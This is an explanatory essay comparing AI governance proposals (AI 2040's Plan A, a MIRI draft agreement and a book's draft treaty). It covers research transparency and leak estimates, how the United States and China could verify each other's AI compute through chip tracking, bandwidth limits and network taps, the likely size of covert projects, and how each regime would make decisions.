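Whatever governments do about chips, they also have to decide who may see the research. Plan A would let nearly everyone see it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains how this would work at the research data centres, where American and Chinese monitors make sure that companies log their work.

Model weights, some datasets and a few technical settings go into a database that no human can view directly. Everything else, including code, prompts and the AI systems' chains of thought, goes into a second database that researchers on the site can read. People outside can request any record in the second database, and whatever leaves the site also goes into a free public archive. Anyone may buy compute at a research centre and run experiments there with the same access as a company's own staff.

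All this material leaves through a channel of about one megabyte per second, and users bid for a share of it. The limit is meant to prevent theft of the weights. According to Astral Codex Ten, copying a model out over the network would take decades. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and a thief with the whole channel could copy it in less than twelve days. The channel could carry about 630 terabytes in twenty years, so the defence works only if future models are hundreds of times larger or if someone notices the traffic.

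The supplement's main argument for so much openness is that it would help regulators make better decisions. Governments will have to judge which methods are too dangerous and when a safety case (a developer's evidence and argument that a system is safe) is good enough. At present, the experts with the latest information work for the companies being regulated. If the evidence were public, competitors, academics and courts could check it.

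Planned Obsolescence describes what the work is like without this access. METR spent months on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its staff had to show in advance how each question bore on misalignment, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss them, because the companies had the right to redact what they shared. A friend of the evaluator compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of a door that might be unlocked.

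Openness should also weaken the incentive to race. For example, a company could drop its neuralese research without worrying that a competitor was pursuing it in secret. Critics in the AI Futures Project discussion replied that companies would still benefit from being first, and that many researchers would rather publish a discovery than hoard it. A podcast host in the discussion reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found the point about researchers compelling and agreed that regulation has to be the main way to slow algorithmic progress. Publication is therefore a weak brake, and Plan A has to rely on regulators whose competence its critics doubt.

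Publication has other drawbacks. Companies would have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could use for free, so governments would need to subsidise it. Companies might also avoid experiments that could make their models look bad, since they could not hide the results. The METR evaluator supports publication but thinks it would be very hard to achieve, because it would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. The evaluator expects the world to end up with something more limited, based on outside auditors.

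The supplement describes two such alternatives, both of which let companies keep training new models. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site with American and Chinese auditors. Reports can leave once both sides have approved them and made any necessary redactions. Researchers can leave too, and algorithms would escape mainly through them. Algorithmic security closes that route by forbidding researchers and auditors to leave or send messages out, so the rest of the world has to trust the auditors inside almost completely.

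### How much would leak

The co-author who wrote about safety taxes estimated how much of all AI progress would reach covert projects under each arrangement. The calculation assumes half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. Compute progress leaks when someone steals the weights of a finished model. The last column gives the share of safety-relevant information that outsiders would have.

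| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals are simple averages:

- total research transparency: 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% = 38.5%
- filtered transparency: 0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 1% = 24%
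- algorithmic security: 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 7.05%

The co-author's table mislabels 67, 47 and 14 per cent as the fractions of algorithmic progress "defended". Its totals are correct only if these are the shares that leak. If the label were right, the totals would be about 22, 27 and 43 per cent, and the most secretive arrangement would leak the most. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the same three numbers as shares leaked.

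Even full publication leaves a third of algorithmic progress protected, mainly because large datasets stay inside the research centres. The supplement describes its leak estimates as very rough and not the work of security experts. The estimates also assume that progress comes equally from algorithms and compute, whereas Plan A tries to get most of it from compute. If 70 per cent came from compute, total research transparency would leak about 27 per cent of overall progress instead of 38. Stolen weights would then make up a larger part of the loss, so security at the data centres would matter more.

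The AI Futures Project accepts the larger leak because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. By the co-author's figures, moving from total to filtered transparency would reduce the leak by 14 percentage points and the safety information available outside by 50 points. But the two figures measure different things, and a little leaked progress could matter more than a lot of public safety information if it contained the one method a covert project lacked.

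### Stopping the research or keeping it secret

The MIRI agreement avoids the choice between openness and secrecy by banning the most dangerous research. If nobody discovers a better training method, nobody can publish or steal it. Scher and colleagues want the bans to be narrow, with little effect outside AI, but would extend them to other AI approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Their plan relies on the field being small, with perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people having the necessary skills. Governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on them. The bans spare governments from guessing which research would leak, but require them to monitor people as well as buildings.

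A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion wanted to restrict publication. The commenter expects researchers who can talk freely to find an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, which would make limits on data centres useless. Scientists have openly shared most of their major advances, including the transformer, so stopping them should slow the field considerably. The commenter cites American controls on military radar and nuclear weapons research as precedents. Under this proposal, only people with security clearance would see advanced AI work, and Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, as Americans would be in Chinese ones.

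One of the scenario's authors replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to them if the political will appeared and governments could limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that both governments would know of any dangerous algorithm the laboratories discovered, and each could run it in secret. The deal would then hold only if both feared misaligned AI so much that neither would use the algorithm even if it could do so undetected. The first commenter accepted that this would be very bad news, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent even if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm. The case for secrecy is therefore that it would delay the discovery, though it would offer no protection afterwards.

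## How could rival states check each other?

A limit on chips, training or research works only if each government can catch the other breaking it. Neither Washington nor Beijing would limit its AI development on the other's word, so both plans assume that each side will cheat if it thinks it can get away with it. The two governments would therefore take joint control of new AI chips, find the chips that already exist, gather nearly all of them in declared data centres and monitor how they are used.

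Monitoring is the most delicate part, because AI data centres hold customers' messages and model weights that are very expensive to produce. An inspector who could read everything could also spy, and a government that expected spying would keep inspectors out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that methods that are both trusted and confidential could help prevent escalation between states. Much of the technical work since then has tried to develop such methods.

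### Counting new chips at the factory

Only a few companies design or manufacture AI chips. The main designers are Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and the manufacturers include TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, both governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check. The United States already restricts where advanced chips may go, but letting each side take part in the other's checks would be new.

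Chip production is also very lopsided. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Those chips would still provide only about 5, 4 and 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in those years. To hide chips equal to half a per cent of world production in 2027, China would have to divert at least a quarter of Huawei's output, and auditors inside the factories would have a good chance of noticing.

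Factory counts cover a growing share of the world's AI compute. If that compute grows fivefold a year, as the AI Futures Project expects at first, chips made before the deal provide a fifth of the total after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. The older chips still matter, because a few hundred thousand of them could support a dangerous project no matter how many new ones exist.

### Finding the chips already in use

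The biggest data centres are hard to hide. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle, more land than 450 football pitches and a few thousand construction workers, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a report from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI follows the construction of such sites on satellite images. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment makes them identifiable, since the chips would overheat without massive chillers. The sites it tracks take between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of power, which gives a rival government plenty of time to notice one.

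Power use is another trace. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so half a million of them need about 350 megawatts before cooling. But newer chips do the same work with less power, so this trace becomes harder to detect as hardware improves.

Investigators would trace smaller sites through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips in these ways. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Scher and colleagues would add mandatory reporting, whistleblowers, intelligence work and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at the other side's demand. They doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because China and the United States would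 each assume that the other was hiding chips.

American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, have already tested chip tracking. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at over 460,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

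The median estimate of smuggled chips exceeds the entire stock that AI 2040 assumes for its hypothetical covert project, so the 98.5 per cent estimate depends on better tracking than export controls have achieved. A joint deal would have some advantages over those controls, since it would require Beijing to report smuggled chips and admit American inspectors, which it has no duty to do today. Ordinary Chinese companies presumably use many of the smuggled chips, and they would want to declare them so that they could keep using them.

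### Telling inference from training

Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors first need to know whether anyone is training a new model. Under the MIRI agreement, they would initially have ongoing physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the agreement's technical staff would develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips so that fewer visits would be needed.

Training and inference (running a finished model) put different loads on the cables between chips. In training, thousands of chips adjust the same model and must keep combining their adjustments, so they exchange a lot of data in every round. In inference, a group of chips receives a question and sends back an answer, and this text uses very little bandwidth.

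Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes using this difference during a slowdown. Data centres would divide their machines into small pods, each just large enough to serve a model of a fixed maximum size. Each pod would have little bandwidth to the outside and only the fast memory and storage it needs.

By a rough calculation, a slow outside connection could let a pod serve users but make joint training with other pods impractical. Suppose the connection carries 10 megabytes per second. A user who receives 50 tokens (short pieces of text) per second needs about 200 bytes per second, so the connection could serve 50,000 users at once. Lucid estimates that Claude Fable has about six trillion parameters. If pods were jointly training a model of that size, and each had to send an adjustment of one byte per parameter, one round would take about a week and ten thousand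 rounds would take 190 years.

Developers are finding ways to train with less communication, so the real margin would be smaller. Lucid claims only that its design can show nobody is covertly training models larger than the current frontier. The MIRI agreement's permit threshold of 10²² FLOP is far lower, so enforcing it inside declared sites would require more detailed checks.

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on real AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. In 2026 the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype that applies such limits to individual trays of chips in a server rack. These tests support the physical principle, but a commercial data centre has many more machines, several kinds of customer and an owner who may not cooperate.

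Inspectors would also want to be sure that a rack holds no data from earlier work. An early Amodo test suggests this is difficult. By one researcher's reading of the results, provably wiping a single rack took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped. One proposed remedy is to keep large storage drives out of the racks.

### Checking records without reading them

Bandwidth limits show roughly what kind of work the chips are doing. To learn which model is running, or whether it is on a permitted list, inspectors need more evidence, and the owner will not want to hand it over. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and its companion post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, set out a way to provide it:

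1. A network tap copies the traffic that enters and leaves a group of chips.
2. A simple device turns each record into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. It signs the hash and sends it to the rival state, while the owner keeps the record.
3. Later, the rival picks some hashes at random and asks for the records behind them.
4. The owner loads those records into a sealed computer with no outside connection. The computer checks them against the hashes and can repeat the recorded work to see whether the declared model really produced the recorded answers.
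5. The computer releases a result in a format both sides agreed in advance, and nothing else.

The owner cannot swap in a false record at step 4, because its hash would not match. The rival never sees customers' messages. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because the parts they share are simple analogue components that both can inspect, and the system repeats each calculation and cross-checks the results.

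Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1 per cent of records are false and inspectors test 500, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If only one record in 10,000 is false, 500 tests would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 46,000 tests to reach 99 per cent. A training run lasts for weeks, so they could spread those tests over the whole period. Sampling can only test records that exist, so somebody still has to inspect the building to confirm that every cable passes through a tap.

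Engineers disagree about where to put the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at the link between its hardware and the outside world, rather than each chip or server. That should require fewer devices, but it would reveal less about what happens inside the cluster. Repeating the work is also complicated, because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question. Chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors differ. The sealed computer would need to control this variation or allow for it, and a generous allowance would let more false records through.

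### How much of the technology is ready

| Part of the system | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellite search for the largest data centres | In use |
| Chip counts from sales records | In use, with wide errors where there is smuggling |
| Joint audits of chip factories by rival states | Untested; export licensing is the nearest equivalent |
| Limits on bandwidth | Laboratory experiments and a 2026 prototype |
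| Network taps | Prototypes by Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo (2026) |
| Sealed computers for checking records | Detailed design |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing the data behind it | Possible later replacement for sealed computers |
| Location and usage controls inside chips | Early development |
| Reliable lie detectors | Assumed in AI 2040 by the end of the 2030s |

Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. He has recommended grants to organisations that work on it, so he knows the field but also has a stake in its success. Cankaya describes several unsolved problems in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. A splitter that copies the light in a fibre weakens the signal, and engineers do not yet know whether they would have to amplify it. Data often travels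 over several lanes at once, which makes it harder to capture. Nobody has shown that factories could make enough secure taps in time. Cankaya wants a demonstration on an inference-only data centre first, and says the work urgently needs more people with networking, hardware and security experience.

Money is a smaller obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and the devices would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. For Stargate Abilene, whose construction and computing equipment cost about $32 billion, that would be $32 million to $320 million.

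AI 2040 begins its deal about a year before AI automates coding. If engineers started work only when the deal was signed, their devices might arrive after that milestone, and the first year would depend on inspectors and crude measures such as disconnecting cables. Replying to a reader under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about open questions in the plan, a co-author of the scenario said that starting earlier would make covert projects less worrying and starting after automated coding would make them much more worrying. Governments could fund a pilot before agreeing on any limits, to learn early whether the one-to-two-year estimate is realistic.

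### How big could a covert project be?

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competently run covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute. The 80 per cent range is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, according to a passage from its analysis that a reader quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States enforces its side competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation.

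The project's figures differ because they describe different things. The median in that analysis is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project. The covert branch of the scenario gives China about 500,000, when the world has about 200 million. The 1.5 per cent of chips that Alexander describes as untraced would be three million, just above the top of the 80 per cent range, so it makes more sense as a near-worst case than as a central estimate.

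One reader could not see why the scenario's covert project needs until about 2043 to match top human experts and 2044 to reach superintelligence, when the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. One of the authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little. Its share of the world's chips is:

500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

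In a race, about half of the world's chips would be doing AI research, so the covert project has 1/200 of the compute that a race would put into research. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that rule, the covert project would run roughly 40 times slower, because 200 is about 10 to the power 2.3 and 5 to the power 2.3 is about 40.

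| Covert compute | Share of 200 million H100e | Research compute in a race, relative to the project | Time to do one year of the race's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | 200x | About 40 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | 67x | About 19 years |
| 3 million H100e | 1.5% | 33x | About 12 years |

The rule is a guess, and these figures come from applying it far outside the range the project proposed it for. They also leave out the published research that a covert project could copy, which is probably one reason the scenario's project takes about 14 years rather than 40. Even so, they roughly match Astral Codex Ten's estimate that a hidden 1.5 per cent would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

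Building more legitimate compute makes a covert project relatively weaker but also harder to detect. When the world has 200 million H100e, inspectors must account for 99.75 per cent of them to rule out a hidden 500,000. If the United States alone had five billion, as its 2032 cap allows, they would have to account for 99.99 per cent of the American stock. One of the scenario's co-authors acknowledges that verification gets harder in this way.

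### What a better algorithm would change

The ratio of 1 to 400 matters only as long as progress needs a great deal of compute. If someone found an algorithm that did the same work with 1/200 of the compute, a project with 500,000 chips could advance as fast as the world's entire research fleet could before the discovery. At the historical rate of improvement, a factor of three a year, developers would reach that efficiency in a little under five years. Plan A aims for a slower rate, but its publication rule would let a covert project learn of an advance almost as soon as the declared companies did.

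Legitimate companies could use the same algorithm, and with 400 times the chips they would still be ahead in a race. But during the pause in the mid-2030s they stay at the capability ceiling for years, so a covert project would only have to pass that fixed level. The chip ratio indicates how far behind the project starts, but whether it passes the ceiling before the pause ends depends on its absolute speed.

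A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* argued that covert chips are a worry by comparing them with the human brain. The reader estimated that a brain needs about one petaFLOP per second (10¹⁵ operations), and that 1.5 million H100e could supply 1.5 million to 6 million times that. With an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain, the covert chips could therefore run millions of human-level minds. One of the scenario's authors replied with Plan A's usual case for relying on chips over algorithms, but that doesn't help if somebody finds such an algorithm anyway. Nobody knows whether one exists for ordinary chips, and the brain estimate is uncertain.

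### Would anyone try, and would anyone notice?

The scenario co-author who wrote about safety taxes estimates a roughly 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to and forces the other parties to respond. The same co-author thinks the likelihood of either side attempting a significant covert project may be low. If so, an actual attempt must have well over a 20 per cent chance of getting that far. For example, if the chance of an attempt were 50 per cent, an attempt would need a 40 per cent chance of getting that far to produce the overall estimate. That is hard to reconcile with the 80,000 Hours summary's claim that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace.

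A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion was more optimistic, at least about a world that had dismantled its chip factories. The participant thought espionage would uncover a covert project with more than 70 per cent probability, and that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably not want one. The participant also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a project without a secret supply of replacements would shrink. If so, a 14-year project would lose most of its original chips long before the end. The authors report that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they are still substantially uncertain.

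### The people who read the evidence

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Good sensors make a violation easier to see, but they do not give a president a reason to admit foreign inspectors. Devices that reveal only an agreed result may make it easier to accept inspection, since the alternative is giving a foreign engineer full access to the building.

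Another critic accepts that Plan A makes cheating visible and costly, but points out that people must still decide whether a gap in the chip count is a bookkeeping error or a sign of a covert project. The critic argues that in the scenario's own account of how the plan could fail, the monitoring works but officials explain away what it finds. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, and leaders approve risky systems because they want their projects to succeed.

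Under Plan A, a government that cheated would lose its newest data centres. The critic answers that this may deter a leader who is planning to cheat, but does nothing about an official who misreads ambiguous evidence because the correct reading would be unwelcome. This problem is less serious between rival states than inside one country, because a Chinese inspector has no loyalty to an American company and would have more reason than an American regulator to report something odd. But both governments could come to value the deal enough to overlook a small violation, and either could exaggerate one if it wanted to leave.

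The AI Futures Project's estimate of covert compute counts what China could acquire without the United States getting *unambiguous* evidence, so American officials might still have plenty of ambiguous evidence. They could honestly read such evidence very differently. Epoch's range for chip smuggling is wide enough that an official who wanted to save a deal could cite 290,000 missing chips, while one who wanted to end it could cite 1.6 million.

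The critic proposes a code of conduct for everyone who handles the evidence, including a commitment to tell the truth even when doing so hurts them personally. But neither government could verify that the other's officials followed it. Agreeing beforehand on how large a discrepancy triggers a challenge inspection would probably help more, because an official who wanted to ignore a gap in the count would then have to break a written rule.

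## Who would set the limits and run the regime?

Someone must have the authority to set FLOP limits, capability ceilings, and rules about suspicious gaps in the chip count. The MIRI agreement gives that authority to the United States and China jointly, and neither can change a limit for long without the other's consent. Plan A leaves each government in charge of its own companies and relies on bargaining to keep national rules similar. Other proposals would set up a global agency with majority voting, or move the most advanced AI work into one international project.

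### The MIRI agreement: a technical staff under two vetoes

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, every state that signs joins the coalition, but an Executive Council holds the power, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. It can also recall the Director-General, who runs the Coalition Technical Body. The Body's staff handle chip tracking, checks on chip use, research controls, model testing and legal compliance.

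This staff does much of the daily work. They receive each country's register of large chip clusters, which governments must update every 90 days, and any transfer of AI chips needs their prior approval. They also keep the list of permitted training techniques and propose changes to the limits.

The Council acts only by consensus, so either member can block a proposal. Each member can also veto any decision of the technical staff. The Council may invite other states to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote. Any party may recommend an amendment, but the Council is free to ignore it. An amendment binds all parties once the Council agrees on it. All parties meet at a review conference every three years. Only Council members pay for the regular budget.

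Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council reflects who leads in AI and keeps the agreement quick to change. They expect other powerful states to bargain for seats, but leave open who might get one. Each new seat would add a veto, so a larger Council would be slower to respond when algorithms improved.

The MIRI team sees the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The threat is superintelligence, whoever builds it, and the draft bases the right to act against it on states' right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter. The coalition model explains features that would be unusual in an ordinary international agency. As allies keep their own armies and spies, the United States and China each run their own verification programme under the agreement. The technical staff must pass everything they learn,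 unfiltered, to both countries. The staff have no intelligence service of their own, because the team thinks every member already has a strong reason to watch for dangerous projects.

The agreement has no article on how a state joins. States would have an incentive to join because AI chip sales between parties would carry a presumption of approval, while sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the consent of both Council members, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and then leave. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, poses a problem because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and accept inspections under a separate arrangement.

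Leaving is much harder. A state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has similar wording, requires 90 days' notice, and Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty that requires as much of a departing member. A government that wanted to leave to race ahead on AI would have little reason to honour these terms.

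### A global agency with majority voting

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same training limits but very different institutions. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose member states would meet at least once a year and have one vote each. They would elect ten members of a fifteen-seat council from across the world's regions for two-year terms. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto. All member states would fund the agency on a scale based on UN contributions.

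Most council decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the head of the agency takes two-thirds. In an emergency the head can change a training limit at once, as in the MIRI agreement, but the change lasts beyond thirty days only if a majority of the council members present vote for it. The council can meet with ten members, so six votes could set the training limit for the whole world without the support of the United States or China.

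The agency would keep the details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, whereas the MIRI agreement would share them with the US and Chinese governments. A developer that submitted its plans to the agency could start after 30 days if the agency had not replied or asked for more time. Under the MIRI agreement, a run could not go ahead if either country's inspector failed to reply.

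Majority voting would make the regime harder to deadlock and would give smaller states some influence. It would also require the two leading AI powers to let other countries outvote them on their own industries, which is probably the biggest obstacle to this design.

### Plan A: national regulators that read one another's rules

Plan A would begin with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each government would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. Because those companies publish their research, foreign officials could see what a company was doing and how its regulator had responded. If regulations differed between countries, governments would negotiate until the rules matched.

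One of the scenario's co-authors argues that a central regulator's staff could not explain their decisions to the public if they saw companies' secrets, and without seeing them could set only crude rules such as compute caps. Full publication avoids both problems, but Plan A's design depends on it. The same co-author does not know how independent national regulators could coordinate and check one another under the more secretive arrangements, in which auditors work inside sealed sites. If companies or security services persuaded governments to drop full publication, Plan A would probably need a central body.

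The participating countries form the Consortium. In the scenario, it decides that publicly released models should be bad at AI research, extends monitoring to robots, and pauses progress at the level of top human experts. It bans a training practice if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe, according to a passage quoted in a critical discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan.

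Kokotajlo compares the working relationship to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, planning together as the wartime staffs did, rather than two delegations that part after signing a treaty. The allies had been near-enemies, and Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project throughout.

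The comparison supports the claim that rivals can cooperate closely without trust. But it fits the MIRI team's coalition less well, because Germany was a third country whose armies both allies could see, whereas the members of an AI coalition are themselves the most likely builders of the AI they fear. They would also have to agree on when a model becomes dangerous, and their own experts may disagree about that.

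### One request under both regimes

Suppose an American company wants to train a new general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the MIRI agreement's upper limit. The US government approves and China objects.

Under the MIRI agreement, the American approval has no effect, because the run is illegal and the United States has promised to prevent it. The company has two possible ways round the ban:

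- The Director-General could grant an exemption, as for a medical or self-driving project, if the work seemed safe. China could veto it.
- The technical staff could propose a higher limit for everyone. China could veto that too. The Director-General's emergency power would not help, since it covers only cases in which waiting would create a security risk, and it lapses after thirty days.

The company could instead shrink the run to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the limit but needs a permit. It would still need written approval from a Chinese inspector at the site, and the draft does not require inspectors to explain a refusal. American inspectors would have the same power in China. If each side refused everything the other proposed, all training above 10²² FLOP would stop. The MIRI team would find this failure tolerable, since the agreement is meant to stop AI progress.

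The case is harder if Washington lets the company go ahead anyway. China could file a formal complaint, which the United States would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer did not satisfy China, the dispute would go to the Council, where the United States has a veto. The Council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, and the same rule seems to apply to finding that a member has broken the agreement. The consensus rule that stops either power from loosening the limits therefore also lets it block a judgment against itself. China would have to rely on its own intelligence and on measures the agreement lets a state take without the Council's prior consent.

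Under Plan A, a company would apply to the American regulator and publish its methods, so Chinese officials would learn of the company's plan at about the same time as its competitors. China would have no vote on the American decision. Chinese regulators would raise any objection with their American counterparts, and the two presidents would take over if that failed. In the scenario's dispute over continual learning, the United States objected and got a ban in both countries by agreeing to be bound by it too.

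With the roles reversed, it is unclear who would win. In Astral Codex Ten's account, both governments raise the ceiling together, which implies that a Chinese refusal would hold it down. But the scenario's test for bans suggests that a refusal might not be enough, since a practice would stay legal until enough influential countries opposed it. With only two countries, a majority weighted by influence is whichever country is stronger. The outcome of the company's request would therefore depend on how much each president cared about it and what else they were bargaining over at the time.

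The table sets the three designs side by side.

| | MIRI agreement | Draft treaty in the book | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that joins | Any state that joins | US and China, later other states with major AI programmes or chip suppliers |
| Who decides | Council of the US and China | Council of 15 states | National regulators, then the Consortium |
| Voting rule | Consensus, with a veto for each Council member | Usually a majority, with no veto | Bargaining |
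| Who inspects | US and Chinese inspectors, with the technical staff | Agency staff | US and Chinese monitors, with published research open to all |
| Lasting change to a limit | Both Council members must agree | Majority of the council | Governments negotiate matching rules |
| US approves, China objects | Refused | Allowed if the agency's head finds it safe and two-thirds of the council agree | Depends on bargaining |

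In the book's version, ten of the council's fifteen votes would pass the exemption, so China would need at least five allies on a full council to block it.

### Is Plan A half a deal?

The critic who quoted the passage about bargaining clout argues that Plan A is only half a deal. In the critic's view, it explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's computing power and how they could destroy each other's data centres, but gives no procedure for settling disagreements before that point. The critic asks whether the plan is to have regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

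An agreement normally narrows what the parties can fight about and the means they can use. The critic's example is the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to produce different outcomes from those that raw power would. But a written procedure can fail when a great power no longer wants it. The WTO's worked for about two decades, but its appeals body stopped hearing cases at the end of 2019 after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

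The critic also doubts that a contest of influence would produce wise rulings. The Consortium makes good choices in the story because the story was written that way, and it is hard to tell which of its decisions are forecasts and which are hopes. A real intergovernmental body might have incentives as bad as those of competing companies, but nobody can check until someone describes how it would work. The critic thinks this description is missing because any procedure that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would give other countries a tie-breaking vote.

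One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well, but offered to adopt any specific arrangement that would work better. Even without one, the author argued, open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation, with governments muddling through case by case.

The critic answered that the lack of structure would make the deal harder to sign. A senior official in Beijing or Washington would be trading a diffuse and uncertain danger from AI for a concrete one, in which a rival could cripple the national economy, and would want to know beforehand how the two sides would handle disputes. The author's reply is a good argument that Plan A beats a race if governments adopt it, but it does not address the critic's objection about whether they would.

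The MIRI agreement has a simple procedure that treats both powers equally: it gives each a veto and keeps a fixed default until both agree to change it. Plan A could borrow this by keeping the ceiling where it is, and each new technique banned, until both governments approve. The worked example would then have a clear answer. But Plan A, unlike the MIRI agreement, needs its ceiling to rise. A government that gained less from growth could withhold its consent to win concessions on tariffs or Taiwan, and the other would come under pressure to leave. That still seems less risky than having no rule, since a stalled ceiling would at least give both sides time to talk.

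### What nuclear and chemical treaties show

Nuclear history partly supports the critic. Under the INF treaty of 1987 and the START treaty of 1991, which limited their missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other and drew their own conclusions, without an outside judge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an outside inspector that monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, but the NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. On AI, the United States and China are in the position the two superpowers were in, so the missile treaties are the closer model for their dealings with each other, and the IAEA is a better guide to how a regime could treat everyone else.

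The IAEA's board has 35 member governments and usually decides by majority, and no member has a veto. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with China and Russia among the three. The board can report a country to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto penalties there. Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council emulates the IAEA board, but it can act only by consensus, which makes it closer to the Security Council. The fifteen-seat council in the book's draft resembles the IAEA board much more.

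The MIRI agreement also models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reverses the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, so an accused state cannot block one alone. Under the MIRI agreement, an inspection needs the consent of every Council member, including the accused state if it sits on the Council. Adopting the convention's rule would remove one of the draft's clearest weaknesses while keeping either power's veto over the limits.

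Technical bodies also depend on their members for information and enforcement. The IAEA learned of undeclared nuclear work in Iran partly from satellite images and documents that governments supplied, and it demanded a special inspection in North Korea based on such intelligence. North Korea refused and in 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. The inspectors had found and reported a discrepancy, but technical staff cannot force a country to comply.

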